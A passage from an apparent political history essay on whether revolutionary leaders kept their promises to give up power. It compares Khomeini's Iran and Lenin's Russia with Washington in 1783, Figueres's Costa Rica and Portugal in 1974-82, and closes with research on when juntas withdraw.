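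Bazargan and Abolhassan Banisadr, an economist who had been one of Khomeini's main aides in France, insisted on the elected assembly that Khomeini had promised. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a cleric close to Khomeini, warned Banisadr that voters would elect ignorant fanatics and that he would regret it. They compromised on a small, 73-seat Assembly of Experts. Several secular parties boycotted the August election, and clerics won more than two-thirds of the seats. The members set the draft aside and added a ruling jurist who would command the armed forces, appoint the senior judges and choose half of the council that could veto laws.

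Khomeini's tone had hardened by August 1979. In a speech on the 17th, *Imam's last warning to the conspirators*, he said it had been a mistake not to act in a revolutionary manner from the start. The authorities closed more than twenty newspapers that month.

Some of Bazargan's ministers tried to stop the Assembly. In October Abbas Amir-Entezam, a former deputy prime minister, proposed dissolving it because it had overrun the month it was given to review the draft. Most of the cabinet agreed, but Khomeini refused. Amir-Entezam was arrested in December, accused of spying for the United States, and spent most of the next two decades in prison. Grand Ayatollah Mohammad Kazem Shariatmadari, a cleric as senior as Khomeini, objected that the new clauses contradicted the sovereignty of the people. The government suppressed protests by his followers in Tabriz, and in 1982 his opponents stripped him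 of his religious rank and confined him to his house until shortly before his death.

Students occupied the American embassy on 4 November 1979, and Khomeini endorsed them. Bazargan resigned two days later. He had complained for months that revolutionary committees and courts answerable to Khomeini ignored his government. Voters approved the new constitution in December, while the country was absorbed by the confrontation with the United States.

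### The removal of Banisadr

For the next eighteen months Khomeini kept part of his promise. He barred clerics from standing in the presidential election of January 1980. UANI, an American pressure group hostile to the Islamic Republic, attributes this to fear of a backlash among secular and moderate Iranians. He also disqualified Masoud Rajavi, leader of the left-wing Islamic group Mojahedin-e Khalq (Halliday, 1982, *We Are the Only Real Threat to Khomeini*). Banisadr won with about 76 percent of the vote.

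The main clerical party won control of parliament that spring and forced a prime minister on Banisadr. Iraq invaded in September. Banisadr spent much of his time at the front as commander in chief, while his opponents accused him of relying on the regular army at the expense of the Revolutionary Guards.

Khomeini did not side with the clerics at once. In February 1981 he told those serving in courts and committees not to meddle in matters beyond their competence, Baker reported from Tehran in *Stern Khomeini attack on clergy*. Diplomats read the warning as a move towards Banisadr, according to Papers Past's *Khomeiny issues rebuke to clergy*. Four months later Khomeini removed Banisadr as commander of the armed forces. On 21 June parliament declared Banisadr unfit for office by 177 votes to one, with many of his supporters staying away. Ali Khamenei was among those who spoke against him,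 telling the deputies that Banisadr lacked the political qualification for the presidency (*Speech by Ali Khamenei in the Islamic Consultative Assembly*). Banisadr went into hiding and escaped to France with Rajavi in July.

The day before the vote, Revolutionary Guards had fired on a huge demonstration the Mojahedin had called to support him. The authorities began executing prisoners almost immediately. On 28 June a bomb killed more than seventy officials of the clerical party, and on 30 August another killed the new president and his prime minister. The government blamed the Mojahedin for both. Courts had executed about 500 political opponents between the revolution and June 1981. In the next four years they executed more than 8,000, including many teenagers and many people who had committed no violence. Khamenei ran for president in October with Khomeini's permission, and clerics then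 held the office for 24 years.

The three aides who had done most to present Khomeini to the world from France, Banisadr, Sadeq Qotbzadeh and Ebrahim Yazdi, all lost their positions. Banisadr said in *Iran's first president says Khomeini betrayed 1979 Islamic revolution* (Irish and Cabrera, 2019) that the betrayal had left some of those who flew home with Khomeini "very bitter". The government executed Qotbzadeh for an alleged plot in 1982. Yazdi, who had interpreted in the interview with MacNeil, resigned with Bazargan and later went to prison. But Hassan Habibi, the main drafter of the first constitution, had believed in the early promises and did not break with the regime. He served as a vice-president under two clerical presidents.

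### From ruling jurist to absolute ruler

In January 1988 Khamenei, then president, said in a sermon that the government had authority only within the framework of religious law. Jansen's *Asserting His Authority, Khomeini Rewrites Koran* describes how Khomeini publicly corrected him a week later. Khomeini wrote that the state took precedence over prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. He also openly claimed a right to break promises, writing that the state could "unilaterally abrogate legitimate agreements which it has made with the people" if they harmed the country or Islam, in the translation in Iran Data Portal's *Admonition to Ayatollah Khamenei on the Limits of the Valiye Faqih's Authority*. The New York Review of Books reported that his lieutenants came to describe parliament, its laws and the constitution as valid only by his permission.

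Hossein-Ali Montazeri, Khomeini's chosen successor, had chaired the Assembly of Experts when it created the office of ruling jurist. In the summer of 1988 he protested when the authorities executed several thousand political prisoners, most of them Mojahedin. Khomeini forced him to give up the succession in March 1989. He then ordered a revision of the constitution, but died in June before it was complete. Clerics chose Khamenei to succeed him, although Khamenei lacked the religious rank that the existing constitution required. The revision removed that requirement, abolished the post of prime minister and described the leader's authority as absolute. Voters approved it in a referendum in July.

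### Had Khomeini already announced clerical rule?

Some readers think that Khomeini deceived nobody, because he had set out his plans years earlier. *Islam and Revolution* (Khomeini, 1981) includes a translation of lectures he gave to seminary students in Najaf, Iraq, in 1970. In them he argues that Islam requires a government, that qualified jurists have the same authority to govern as the Prophet had, and that clerics should work towards taking power. The last lecture is a programme for doing so. Even in January 1979, in *Elucidating the stands of Islam and the future policies of Iran*, he told a reporter from *The Times* that religious leadership meant the leadership of scholars "in all aspects of the society". Later in the interview he described his own role as guidance.

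Khomeini's 1970 lectures are good evidence of what he believed, but they do not cancel the assurances he later gave in interviews. The shah's government had banned the book of the lectures, and most of the millions who marched against the shah had never read it. The interviews were more recent and reached a far larger audience, partly through tapes and foreign broadcasts. Either he still held the views he had taught in 1970 and his assurances were misleading, or he had changed his mind and later returned to those views. In both cases, allies who relied on his word did not get what it had led them to expect.

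Khomeini does not look like he was following a detailed plan in 1979 and 1980. If he had been determined to install a ruling jurist, he would have had little reason to endorse the June 1979 draft constitution, which did not include one, or to keep clerics from running for president. But he may not have cared much about the text, because the revolutionary committees and courts obeyed him regardless of the law. The draft would therefore have left him in charge for life. On this reading, he was sure that clerics should have the last word but flexible about which offices would give it to them.

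Khomeini gave his own explanation in remarks that Quotewise reproduces without a date. According to him, he had always said that clerics would return to their own work, but experience had shown that laymen in office did not follow the revolution's path, so "we temporarily deviate from our original word". In another of these remarks, he admitted that what he had said before the revolution was not true. The remarks are unusually frank for a ruler and may be sincere. His explanation also means that he would keep the promise only while other people governed as he would have.

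Lenin's supporters could also point to an early warning. At a party congress in 1903, Georgi Plekhanov, then Russia's leading Marxist, said that if an election produced a bad parliament, revolutionaries should try to dissolve it within two weeks. Lenin quoted the speech in the party newspaper shortly before the Constituent Assembly opened. Few of the people who voted in the Assembly elections can have known about the speech.

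### How much did war force?

| Broken promise | Date | Armed threat at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bolsheviks dissolve the Constituent Assembly | January 1918 | Armistice with Germany; scattered fighting at home |
| Cheka begins to shoot suspects without trial | February 1918 | German army advancing on Petrograd |
| Communists ban factions | March 1921 | Main enemy armies defeated; Kronstadt and peasant revolts |
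| Stalin destroys the party's old leadership | 1937–38 | No invasion, though Stalin feared one |
| Assembly of Experts creates the ruling jurist | Autumn 1979 | Kurdish revolt; no foreign war |
| Parliament removes Banisadr and executions multiply | June 1981 | Iraqi army on Iranian soil |
| Khamenei becomes president | October 1981 | Iraqi invasion; bombings in Tehran |
| New constitution makes the leader's authority absolute | July 1989 | Ceasefire with Iraq for almost a year |

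War and violence explain some of these steps well. Without the German advance, the February 1918 decree would probably not have been issued, and the bombings of 1981 killed the lay president whom Khamenei replaced. But in both countries, the decisions that settled who would hold final authority came before the main war or after it. Russia's full-scale civil war began four months after Lenin closed the Assembly, and Iraq invaded nine months after Iranians approved the constitution.

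The broken promises also helped to cause the fighting. In June 1918 Socialist Revolutionary deputies set up a rival government on the Volga in the name of the Constituent Assembly and raised an army. This fits Levitsky and Way's account of revolutions. It also weakens the defence that war left Lenin no choice but to break his promises, since he had warning of the danger. When his government arrested liberal leaders in December 1917, it acted under a decree that already accused them of civil war.

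The evidence that leaders decided at the start to break their promises is stronger for Russia than for Iran. Lenin wanted to postpone the election before it took place, and his party had decided how to respond to the Assembly before it met. He had not planned everything that followed, and nothing suggests that the Bolsheviks who voted to ban factions foresaw the purges of 1937. Khomeini was less consistent. If the president had been more acceptable to the clerics, laymen might have continued to hold the office for years. But as far as anyone can tell, Khomeini never wavered on his own right to overrule the president.

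### Where the promises might have held

Some Bolsheviks tried to restrain Lenin within days of the takeover. The railway workers' union threatened to stop the trains unless all the socialist parties formed a government together. When Lenin broke off the talks, four commissars resigned, warning that a purely Bolshevik government could survive only by political terror. The executive committee had the legal right to replace the remaining commissars. Instead it voted narrowly to let the council of commissars issue decrees without its prior approval, and Lenin and other commissars voted on their own powers. Most of those who had resigned soon returned to work. A wider coalition would at least have included parties that wanted the Constituent Assembly to meet.

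The Assembly had a popular mandate but nobody to defend it. According to an organiser of the demonstration on the Assembly's opening day, soldiers in two Petrograd regiments were willing to march armed, but the Socialist Revolutionary leaders insisted on an unarmed protest. They reasonably feared bloodshed, and the Bolsheviks might have won the fight anyway.

The Communist leadership had a better opportunity in 1924. Before his death that January, Lenin had dictated a note recommending that the party remove Stalin as general secretary. The Central Committee heard it in May, but Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who were allied with Stalin against Trotsky, persuaded it to keep him. The committee had the power to remove him, like Myerson's strong court, but its leading members were more afraid of one another than of Stalin. By the time they changed their minds, he had filled the party's offices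 with his own people, and in 1936 he had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot.

Iran's liberals may have lost their best chance of limiting clerical rule by insisting on the elected assembly they had been promised. If they had accepted a referendum on the draft constitution in the summer of 1979, the country would probably have had a constitution with no ruling jurist, and Khomeini's successor would have had no legal claim to his powers. They could not have known how the assembly election would go, though Rafsanjani had warned them. Electing an assembly did not restrain the new rulers in either country. The Bolsheviks closed Russia's Constituent Assembly after losing the election, and Khomeini's followers used their majority in Iran's assembly to write his authority into law.

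Iran's constitution allows clerics in a later, permanent Assembly of Experts, elected by the public, to dismiss the leader. Since 1990, however, the council that vets laws has also decided who may stand for that assembly. The leader appoints half of the council's members, and the head of the judiciary, whom he also appoints, nominates the candidates for the other half.

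## Case histories of kept promises: the United States, Costa Rica and Portugal

José Figueres won a civil war in Costa Rica in 1948 and installed a junta. Seven months later, in December, Costa Ricans elected an assembly to write a constitution, and his allies won four of the 45 seats. Lenin had closed Russia's constituent assembly after his party won a much larger share of the seats. Figueres let the Costa Rican assembly meet, accepted its rejection of his draft constitution, and handed over the presidency in November 1949, on the date he had agreed eighteen months earlier.

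The winners of the American War of Independence and the officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 also gave up power, though the Portuguese officers took years longer than they had promised. All three cases are well known because they ended well, but each promise was nearly broken, and the records show who could have broken it and what stopped them.

### The United States, 1783

George Washington took command of the Continental Army in June 1775 under a commission from Congress, the assembly of delegates from the rebelling colonies. That month he told New York's provincial congress that his soldiers were still citizens and would gladly return to private life once they had secured their liberty. This promise to leave depended on an event rather than a date. In December 1776 Congress gave him power for six months to raise troops, take supplies and arrest people who refused its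 currency. He used these powers sparingly and never tried to make them permanent.

The fighting largely ended with the British surrender at Yorktown in October 1781, but most of the army stayed together near Newburgh, New York, to wait for a treaty. Its officers had long gone unpaid and worried about their arrears and retirement pay, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Newburgh Address, 15 March 1783*. In 1780 Congress had promised them half pay for life, but it had no power to tax, and the states sent it little money. The officers petitioned Congress in the winter of 1782–83 and got no firm answer. Some politicians who wanted a stronger Congress, including Alexander Hamilton, hoped that an angry army would frighten the states into letting Congress raise taxes.

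On 10 March 1783 an unsigned note called the officers to a meeting the next day. Teaching American History's *The Newburgh Address* reproduces the longer address that came with it. Major John Armstrong wrote the address as a fellow soldier who had left private life with regret. He urged the officers to stop petitioning Congress and threaten it. If peace came before they were paid, they should refuse to disband. If the war went on, they should march into the wilderness and leave the country undefended. Historians still disagree about whether anyone behind the address wanted a coup or wanted only to frighten Congress.

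Washington cancelled the meeting, informed Congress and called another meeting for 15 March. He appeared there without warning, according to the introduction to his *The Newburgh Address*. In his speech, which the American Revolution Institute publishes as *George Washington's Newburgh Address, March 15, 1783*, he called the anonymous summons "subversive of all order and discipline". He then tried to read a letter from a congressman aloud, stumbled over it and put on spectacles, remarking that he had grown grey in the service of his country and was now going blind. Some officers wept. After he left, the officers voted to declare their confidence in Congress.

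The officers could have broken the army's promise that week, and Washington did more than anyone else to stop them. If he had joined them or stayed away, they might well have sent their threat, but they would have struggled to carry it out. They had no money and no other leader whom the whole army would follow. They depended on the states for food, and their men came from thirteen states with their own governments and militias. Congress also gave way a little a week after the meeting, when it offered the officers five years' full pay in place of half pay for life.

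Congress then sent most of the soldiers home, many of them still unpaid. In June several hundred mutinous troops surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress was meeting, and the delegates fled to Princeton. In October Congress formally discharged the men who had enlisted for the war, as Washington recalled in his *Farewell Orders to the Armies of the United States*. By December Washington commanded fewer than a thousand men.

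Washington resigned on 23 December at Annapolis, before delegates from only seven states. His *Resignation Address* begins with the "great events on which my resignation depended", meaning independence and peace, so he treated the condition he had set in 1775 as binding. In its reply, Congress praised him for "invariably regarding the rights of the civil power" throughout the war (*United States Congress to George Washington*, American Revolution Institute).

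Washington is probably the best-known exception to the formal models, in which rulers leave only when someone can force them out, though he is only a partial one. Congress could not have forced him out, since it had recently fled from a few hundred of its own soldiers. But he had never governed the country, so he gave up much less in December than a junta does when it leaves office. Throughout the war, thirteen elected legislatures had made the laws and collected the taxes, and to rule he would have had to defeat them with an army that had mostly gone home.

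Washington's conduct in March is better evidence of his character, because the army was still together and its officers were looking for a leader. A more ambitious man could at least have waited to see what their threat achieved. Hillman's *Resignation of Military Commission* describes the rewards that followed his resignation, which were public admiration and, after the country adopted a new constitution, unanimous election as president. But nobody in 1783 could have known there would be a president, so his resignation is hard to explain as a calculated step towards that office.

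Congress did not treat the army as well in return. The American Revolution Institute notes that it still had not paid the officers and soldiers when Washington resigned. Congress eventually gave them certificates of debt, which many sold for a small fraction of their face value. When the new federal government began honouring the certificates in 1790, it paid the current holders, who were often speculators.

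The Americans did far worse at keeping to their best-known statement of principle. The Declaration of Independence of 1776 stated that all men are created equal and have a right to liberty, when about one in five people in the new country lived in slavery. The Declaration contained no deadline or specific measure, so a strict researcher might not count it as a pledge. But slavery contradicts it on any ordinary reading. By January 1777, a group of Black petitioners in Massachusetts had already asked the legislature for freedom on the same grounds that the colonists had used against Britain.

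In May 1783, two months after persuading his officers to respect Congress, Washington met the British commander, Guy Carleton, and asked him to return people who had escaped from American slaveholders. The draft peace treaty required Britain to leave such "property" behind. Carleton refused, saying that Britain had promised the escapees freedom, and about 3,000 Black people sailed from New York with the British that year.

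In Massachusetts, where few people owned slaves, judges in the early 1780s read words similar to the Declaration's in the state constitution as incompatible with slavery, which soon disappeared there. Further south, slaveholders dominated the legislatures and held much of their wealth in enslaved people. The federal constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people until 1808 and required states to return those who escaped. The number of people in slavery rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Washington kept his promise by giving up a command he seems to have been glad to leave, but keeping the Declaration's promise would have cost many of the new country's most powerful men their fortunes, and the people it would have freed had no vote.

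### Costa Rica, 1948–1949

Otilio Ulate, a newspaper publisher, won Costa Rica's presidential election in February 1948, but on 1 March Congress annulled the result. Supporters of his opponent, the former president Rafael Ángel Calderón, controlled Congress in alliance with the Communists. Figueres, a coffee farmer who had been preparing a revolt for years, began a war eleven days later in the name of the stolen election. About 2,000 people died in roughly six weeks of fighting.

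By mid-April Figueres had taken Cartago, and a Communist militia was defending San José, the capital. Figueres met the Communist leader, Manuel Mora, in the hills between the two cities. By Mora's account, Figueres promised to preserve the country's new labour and social security laws and to let the Communist party operate. A written agreement, signed at the Mexican embassy on 19 April, guaranteed the lives and property of the losing side and ruled out reprisals. The militia then gave up its weapons.

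Figueres, who claimed to have fought for Ulate, now controlled the only effective army in the country. The promise to Ulate was probably weakest at this point, before anyone had written it down. Figueres wanted to found what he called a Second Republic, and many of his fighters did not want to hand their victory to Ulate, a conservative publisher. On 1 May the two men compromised. A junta under Figueres would rule without a congress for eighteen months from 8 May and then give the presidency to Ulate for a full term. As Arce Gómez (2011) explains in *Notas sobre la Asamblea Nacional Constituyente de 1949*, the pact also committed the junta to call an election for a constituent assembly, which could extend the junta's term by six months.

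Ulate had bargaining power because Figueres had justified the war as a defense of Ulate's election victory. According to the minutes of the Asamblea Nacional Constituyente, the constituent assembly, a deputy later argued that the revolt would have had no justification without that victory, because people would not have fought for an abstraction like a Second Republic. He added that if winning the war entitled Figueres to rule, then defeating the Germans would have entitled General Eisenhower to the presidency of the United States.

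The junta did not respect every election result, and it annulled the congressional vote, which Calderón's party had won on the same day as the presidential election was held. Governing without a congress, it also nationalised the banks and imposed a 10 percent tax on large fortunes. One deputy complained in the Asamblea Nacional Constituyente that eleven people around a table had decreed such an important measure without consulting the public. He added that the pact itself violated a principle people had fought for by allowing eighteen months of rule without a congress.

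On 1 December 1948 Figueres abolished the army, knocking a piece out of the wall of its headquarters with a sledgehammer. The assembly later wrote the ban on a permanent army into the constitution. The decision was risky, because Calderón was gathering men in Nicaragua with the support of its dictator and invaded nine days later. Figueres fought back with volunteers and appealed to the Organization of American States, which helped end the conflict. Abolition also served his own interests, because it got rid of an officer corps that had supported his enemies and meant that Ulate would not inherit an army to use against Figueres.

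The invasion gave Figueres a good excuse to delay or suspend the constituent assembly. It began two days after the assembly election, in which Ulate's party had won 34 of the 45 seats. But the assembly opened on schedule in January. According to the Asamblea Nacional Constituyente's *Acta Nº 2*, the junta asked the assembly at its second session to ratify Ulate's election and to extend the junta's own term. The assembly promptly ratified the election.

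The second request set off a long argument. A letter to the Asamblea Nacional Constituyente supported the extra six months on the grounds that the pact had envisaged up to two years because the junta needed that long to begin its programme. Another debate concerned the junta's power to make laws. According to the *Acta Nº 33*, the deputy Vargas Fernández warned that the proposed wording would in practice let the junta legislate until May 1950. He said he had accepted rule without a congress only because of the pact, which ended such rule on 8 November 1949. Others in the assembly argued about whether the pact bound deputies who had not signed it. One answered that members of Ulate's party had known its terms when they stood for election, but that nothing in it obliged them to approve what the junta had done.

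These deputies used the text of the agreement to hold to account a government that had won a war and still ruled by decree. They seem to have felt safe doing so, unlike the French deputies who renewed the Committee of Public Safety's powers every month in 1794.

The most dangerous week came in April 1949. On 2 April Edgar Cardona, the minister of public security, seized barracks in San José and demanded that Figueres dismiss two ministers and reverse the bank nationalisation and the wealth tax. With the army gone, he had few organised units to call on, and forces loyal to the junta defeated him within about a day. Several people died. If Cardona had won, an officer who had not signed the pact would have been in charge, and nobody can say whether he would have honoured it.

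Days later the assembly rejected the junta's draft constitution, which gave the state a large role in the economy, and chose to work from the 1871 constitution instead. Figueres had just put down a revolt and could have blamed the assembly for encouraging it, but he accepted the vote. His four allies in the assembly got some of the draft's ideas adopted as amendments. The resulting constitution, reproduced by the Biblioteca Virtual Miguel de Cervantes as *Constitución Política de la República de Costa Rica de 1949*, makes it sedition for any person or group to take over the rights of the people.

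The junta left on 8 November 1949, without the extra six months. By then Figueres had already carried out the parts of his programme he cared about most, and his opponents had not reversed the bank nationalisation. He was also 43 and popular. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s encyclopedia entry *Founding Junta of the Second Republic*, he had hoped to stand for vice-president that year, but the assembly barred people who held government posts. He won the presidency by a wide margin in 1953, and when his party's candidate lost in 1958, he handed over to the winner. That handover makes it harder to argue that he left in 1949 only because he expected to return soon.

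Figueres broke his word to the Communists. The junta kept the labour and social security laws, but it outlawed the party in July 1948, three months after the guarantees, and drove many of its members into prison or exile. During the December invasion, soldiers took six prisoners, among them Communists and trade unionists, off a railway car and shot them at Codo del Diablo. The assembly then banned such parties in the constitution. The Communists had given up their weapons in exchange for Figueres's promise, so they had no way to make him keep it. Ulate had no weapons either, but Figueres needed Ulate's election victory to justify the war.

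Figueres also let down some foreign allies. In 1947 he had signed a pact with exiles from Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic, who would help him win power and then use Costa Rica as a base against their own dictators. They sent him arms and fighters. After the invasion, under pressure from the Organization of American States, he disbanded their forces before they had overthrown either dictator.

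### Portugal, 1974–1982

The Portuguese officers who ended 48 years of dictatorship on 25 April 1974 had first organised over promotions. According to Rato (2000), in *As Forças Armadas e a Democracia Portuguesa, 1974-1982*, a decree of July 1973 let former conscript officers join the permanent corps after a shortened course and overtake some career officers in seniority. About 150 officers met that September to draft a protest. They were also tired of fighting independence movements in Africa, where the war was in its thirteenth year, and by March 1974 they were arguing that only a democratic government could end it. Democracy was not what first brought the officers together, but Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, overstate this when they say it was not a goal at the outset of the coup.

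The soldiers, who called themselves the Armed Forces Movement, published their programme the next day. As translated in Eines' *Programa del Moviment de les Forces Armades Portugueses* (2024), it promised an election for a constituent assembly within twelve months, by universal, direct and secret vote. A junta of senior officers would oversee a civilian government until the country had elected a parliament and president under the new constitution. The junta would then dissolve, and the armed forces would confine themselves to defending the country. Rato calculates that on this timetable the military should have left politics by early 1976.

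Such detail was new in Portugal. The officers who took power in 1926 had promised only order and efficient, honest administration, according to *25 de abril de 1974*, and had no plan for what would follow. António de Oliveira Salazar had a plan, and he built the dictatorship that another group of officers overthrew in 1974.

The programme was clear about elections but vaguer about everything else. It called for a political rather than military solution to the African wars without specifying one, because those behind the coup disagreed about what it should be. General António de Spínola, whom the junta chose as president, wanted a federation with the colonies, while the younger officers wanted to leave quickly. They forced him to accept independence in July and to resign in September. The programme had also said that the nation would decide colonial policy after a frank debate, but the officers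 settled the main terms of independence before anyone had voted.

With Spínola gone, the younger officers split. One faction, around the prime minister, Colonel Vasco Gonçalves, worked closely with the Communist Party and wanted the Movement to lead a socialist revolution. Another wanted socialism too, but only with free elections and several parties. On 11 March 1975 Spínola took part in a failed attack on a barracks in Lisbon, which gave the radicals their chance. The Movement held a disorderly meeting that night. *A pacted transition* (Castaño, 2024) reports that most of those present wanted to cancel the constituent election or postpone it indefinitely, and that they failed only because the new president, General Francisco da Costa Gomes, strongly opposed it.

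The meeting did approve the nationalisation of major industries and created a Council of the Revolution, a body of officers with power to legislate. This broke another part of the programme, which had left fundamental reforms to the elected assembly. A week later Costa Gomes postponed the election by about two weeks, and the parties feared he would postpone it again. Rato argues that the officers reluctantly went ahead because of pressure from moderates in the Movement and because of the promise itself, whose one-year deadline everyone knew was 25 April.

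In return for the election, the parties signed a pact on 11 April that guaranteed the Council a supervisory role for at least three years under the future constitution and gave an assembly of officers a share in choosing the president. According to Castaño, the officers had accepted almost none of the parties' counterproposals, and Rato quotes a naval officer who later said that the parties had signed under severe coercion. The Socialist leader, Mário Soares, told Time, in *Portugal shaping a dynamic future*, that the country needed the Movement's strength to guide it towards democracy. He may have meant it, but he also had good reason not to quarrel with the army before the vote.

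The election took place on 25 April 1975, the last day the programme allowed. Turnout was nearly 92 percent. Some radical officers had asked people to cast blank ballots to show support for the Movement, but only about 7 percent of ballots were blank or spoiled. The Socialists and the two main parties to their right won 72 percent of the vote. The result did not change who governed. Gonçalves said that election results did not determine revolutions, and in July the Movement's assembly approved a plan for popular councils that left out the newly elected deputies.

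The Socialists then left the government and held large rallies against Gonçalves. Dahl and Gleditsch cite research finding that the anti-communist demonstrations of 1975 strengthened the moderate officers and shifted the balance of power inside the army. In August nine members of the Council published a statement against imposing a revolution on an unwilling country, and by September they and their allies had removed Gonçalves and most of his supporters from power. The elected assembly had no soldiers of its own, but it was now defended by officers who commanded troops. Russia's elected assembly never gained such defenders.

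Portugal came closest to civil war in November. Building workers besieged the assembly for more than a day, and the government suspended its work in protest at the army's failure to protect it. On 25 November left-wing paratroopers seized several air bases. Units under Lieutenant Colonel António Ramalho Eanes defeated them within days, with few deaths.

Even after the revolutionaries lost, the victors could have ended the move to democracy. Some of them wanted to outlaw the Communist Party, as Figueres had done, which might have driven a large and well-organised party underground in a country full of weapons. The Communists had not joined the revolt in force, and the day after it Ernesto Melo Antunes, a leader of the nine, said on television that Portugal could not build socialism without them. They stayed in the government and later voted for the constitution.

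The parties now had the strength to renegotiate. In talks that began in December, the officers gave up their assembly and agreed that voters would elect the president directly. They still wanted a say in the choice of prime minister and wide powers to veto laws. Francisco Sá Carneiro, leader of the second-largest party, called their proposal a military dictatorship with a liberal façade, and the officers withdrew some of these demands. Under the second pact, signed on 26 February 1976, the Council kept control over military law and could rule on whether other laws were constitutional. The Constituent Assembly copied most of the pact into the constitution that April. Sousa (2019), in *Os Pactos MFA-Partidos e as origens do sistema de governo da Constituição*, concludes that the Movement contributed more than anyone else to the constitution's system of government.

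By 1976 the Portuguese officers had kept only part of their promise. They held the constituent election on time, and voters chose a parliament in April 1976 and a president in June. But a body of unelected officers remained above the parliament and repeatedly blocked laws that would have reopened banking to private companies.

Eanes won the presidency with 62 percent of the vote. He also headed the armed forces and the Council, and in another country that much power might have produced a dictator. Eanes used it to weaken the Council. From August 1976 its members had to choose between their seats and commanding troops. Castaño describes the Council that remained as a gilded cage for revolutionary officers, who kept impressive constitutional powers but lost their influence in the barracks. In 1980 Eanes agreed to give up command of the armed forces in return for Socialist support for his re-election.

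President Eanes did not want to go as far as the parties did. In 1982 they used a two-thirds majority to amend the constitution and abolish the Council of the Revolution, over objections from Eanes, the Council and the Communists. Eanes then vetoed a law that put the armed forces under a civilian minister, and parliament passed it again unchanged. Diogo Freitas do Amaral, the minister who had drafted it, said that its purpose was to keep the promises of 25 April. The army did nothing to stop it. By then its traditional chain of command had recovered, and the officers with most reason to defend the Council no longer led troops. The military had given up its political role about six years later than its programme implied.

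### What the three cases have in common

In each country, the armed winners had already publicly accepted civilians' claim to power. Congress had given Washington his commission, Figueres had said he was fighting to uphold the election Ulate won, and the Portuguese officers had promised an assembly in their first statement. Lenin had also promised to respect an elected assembly, but he had loyal troops in the capital and closed it anyway. In the other three countries, nobody who wanted to stay in power had firm control of an army when it mattered. Washington's army was unpaid and soon went home, Figueres disbanded his, and Portugal's split.

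The winners also had little to fear from giving up power, far less than the French deputies who reserved seats for themselves in 1795. Washington went back to a large estate, and Figueres could expect to compete for office again. The Portuguese officers on the winning side kept their careers, and some kept a seat on the Council for another six years.

Washington, Figueres and the Portuguese officers gave up power to people whose cooperation they needed, while others who relied on the winners' promises did much worse. Enslaved Americans did not gain the liberty that the Declaration had called a right of all men until 1865, after a civil war. Costa Rica's Communists could not legally run in elections under their own name until 1975. Portuguese voters who opposed the nationalisations of 1975 had an easier remedy because they could elect a parliament, which in 1989 removed the constitutional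 ban on selling the companies back to private owners.

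## Institutions that went with kept promises

Costa Rica's junta had no army by the time it left office, and Portugal's officers were too divided to rule together. Both coalitions had also set a public deadline, but so had Burkina Faso's junta, which ignored its own. To find out whether an institution helps, researchers need to know how coalitions without it behaved, and whether those that accepted it would have kept their promises anyway.

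### Which juntas withdraw

Sebastian Elischer and Justin Hoyle, political scientists at the University of Florida, compared juntas that gave up power with juntas that kept it. As Elischer explained in The Conversation in 2023, they counted a withdrawal only if the junta neither took part nor interfered in the elections after the coup. This test is stricter than Goemans and Marinov's, which counts a competitive election even if the coup leader wins it. Juntas withdrew in half of 32 cases after 1989. Those that didn't withdraw usually rigged the vote for their own candidate.

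They studied 12 of these transitions closely. Three followed coups in Thailand (1991, 2006, 2014), three in Niger (1996, 1999, 2010), and two each in Egypt (2011, 2013), Fiji (2000, 2006) and Mauritania (2005, 2008). Comparing several coups in one country helps rule out explanations such as national culture. Thailand's army withdrew after the 2006 coup but not after the 2014 one. According to The Loop's *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies*, the junta formed its own party before the 2019 election, and after the election the commission it had appointed to run elections changed the formula for distributing seats in that party's favour.

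Elischer and Hoyle tested four explanations: how united the armed forces were, how well parties and civil society could mobilise against the junta, how much leverage donors had, and how much the country depended on trade with its region and the West. The unity of the armed forces mattered most, followed by civil society. Neither dependence on aid nor membership in an international organisation with rules against coups had any visible influence.

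Elischer's account of unity is harder to follow. He writes that united armies tend to withdraw because governing would divide them. But he also argues that if a coup responded to a threat to the country's territory, public order or the army's own pay and reputation, the junta can count on the whole army and so is likely to stay. After a coup with other motives, the junta either does not seek power or meets resistance in the ranks and withdraws. His account seems to imply that an outsider should ask whether the rest of the army would support that particular junta in staying.

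Elischer and Hoyle found this pattern in all 12 cases, but they knew how each case had ended when they judged the motives for the coup. Elischer's comments on newer coups are a better test. In 2023 he thought that the juntas of Sudan, Mali, Burkina Faso and Chad had the army behind them and were unlikely to restore civilian rule, and none of them has. He expected more volatility in Guinea and Niger, where part of the army had acted alone, but both coup leaders were still in power at the end of 2025, which suggests that army support can come after a coup as well as before it.

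Many of the withdrawals also nearly failed. In Burkina Faso, the presidential guard arrested the interim leaders in September 2015, weeks before an election. Protesters and the regular army reversed the coup within about a week.

### Dividing or abolishing armed force

Meng, Paine and Powell (2022), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that a ruler shares power only if he gives his partners some means of punishing him if he breaks the deal. A well-paid ministry without such means is just a payment, which he can stop. Where courts and parliaments are weak, the partners usually need armed force. The Kurds of northern Iraq, for example, had their own militia, which could fight the government in Baghdad if it broke its promises of regional autonomy.

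But partners who can defend their share by force can also try to take more. When wars with the United States weakened Iraq's central government in 1991 and 2003, the Kurds used their militia and regional government to gain de facto independence. Paine notes that in Africa, members of ethnic groups with posts in the central government launch coups more often than members of excluded groups, and succeed more often. Rulers therefore often keep the defence ministry for themselves.

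Afghanistan's Peshawar Accord of 1992 relied on force being divided among the main parties, each of which had its own fighters. The first president, Sibghatullah Mojaddedi, stepped down after two months as agreed. His successor, Burhanuddin Rabbani, stayed on after his four months, and the parties fought over Kabul, wrecking much of the city. *From Rebelling to Ruling* argues that whether victorious rebels manage to take over the state depends partly on how power was distributed among the rebel organisations before they won.

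Rebels who win as a single organisation may find it easier to trust one another. Meng and Paine (2022), in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, start from the finding that regimes founded by rebels tend to last a very long time. They argue that in a long war, a rebel leader has to give his commanders real control over troops to win battles. By the time they take the capital, he and his commanders have dealt with one another for years, unlike officers who met in secret a few weeks before a coup, so his promises to share power are more believable.

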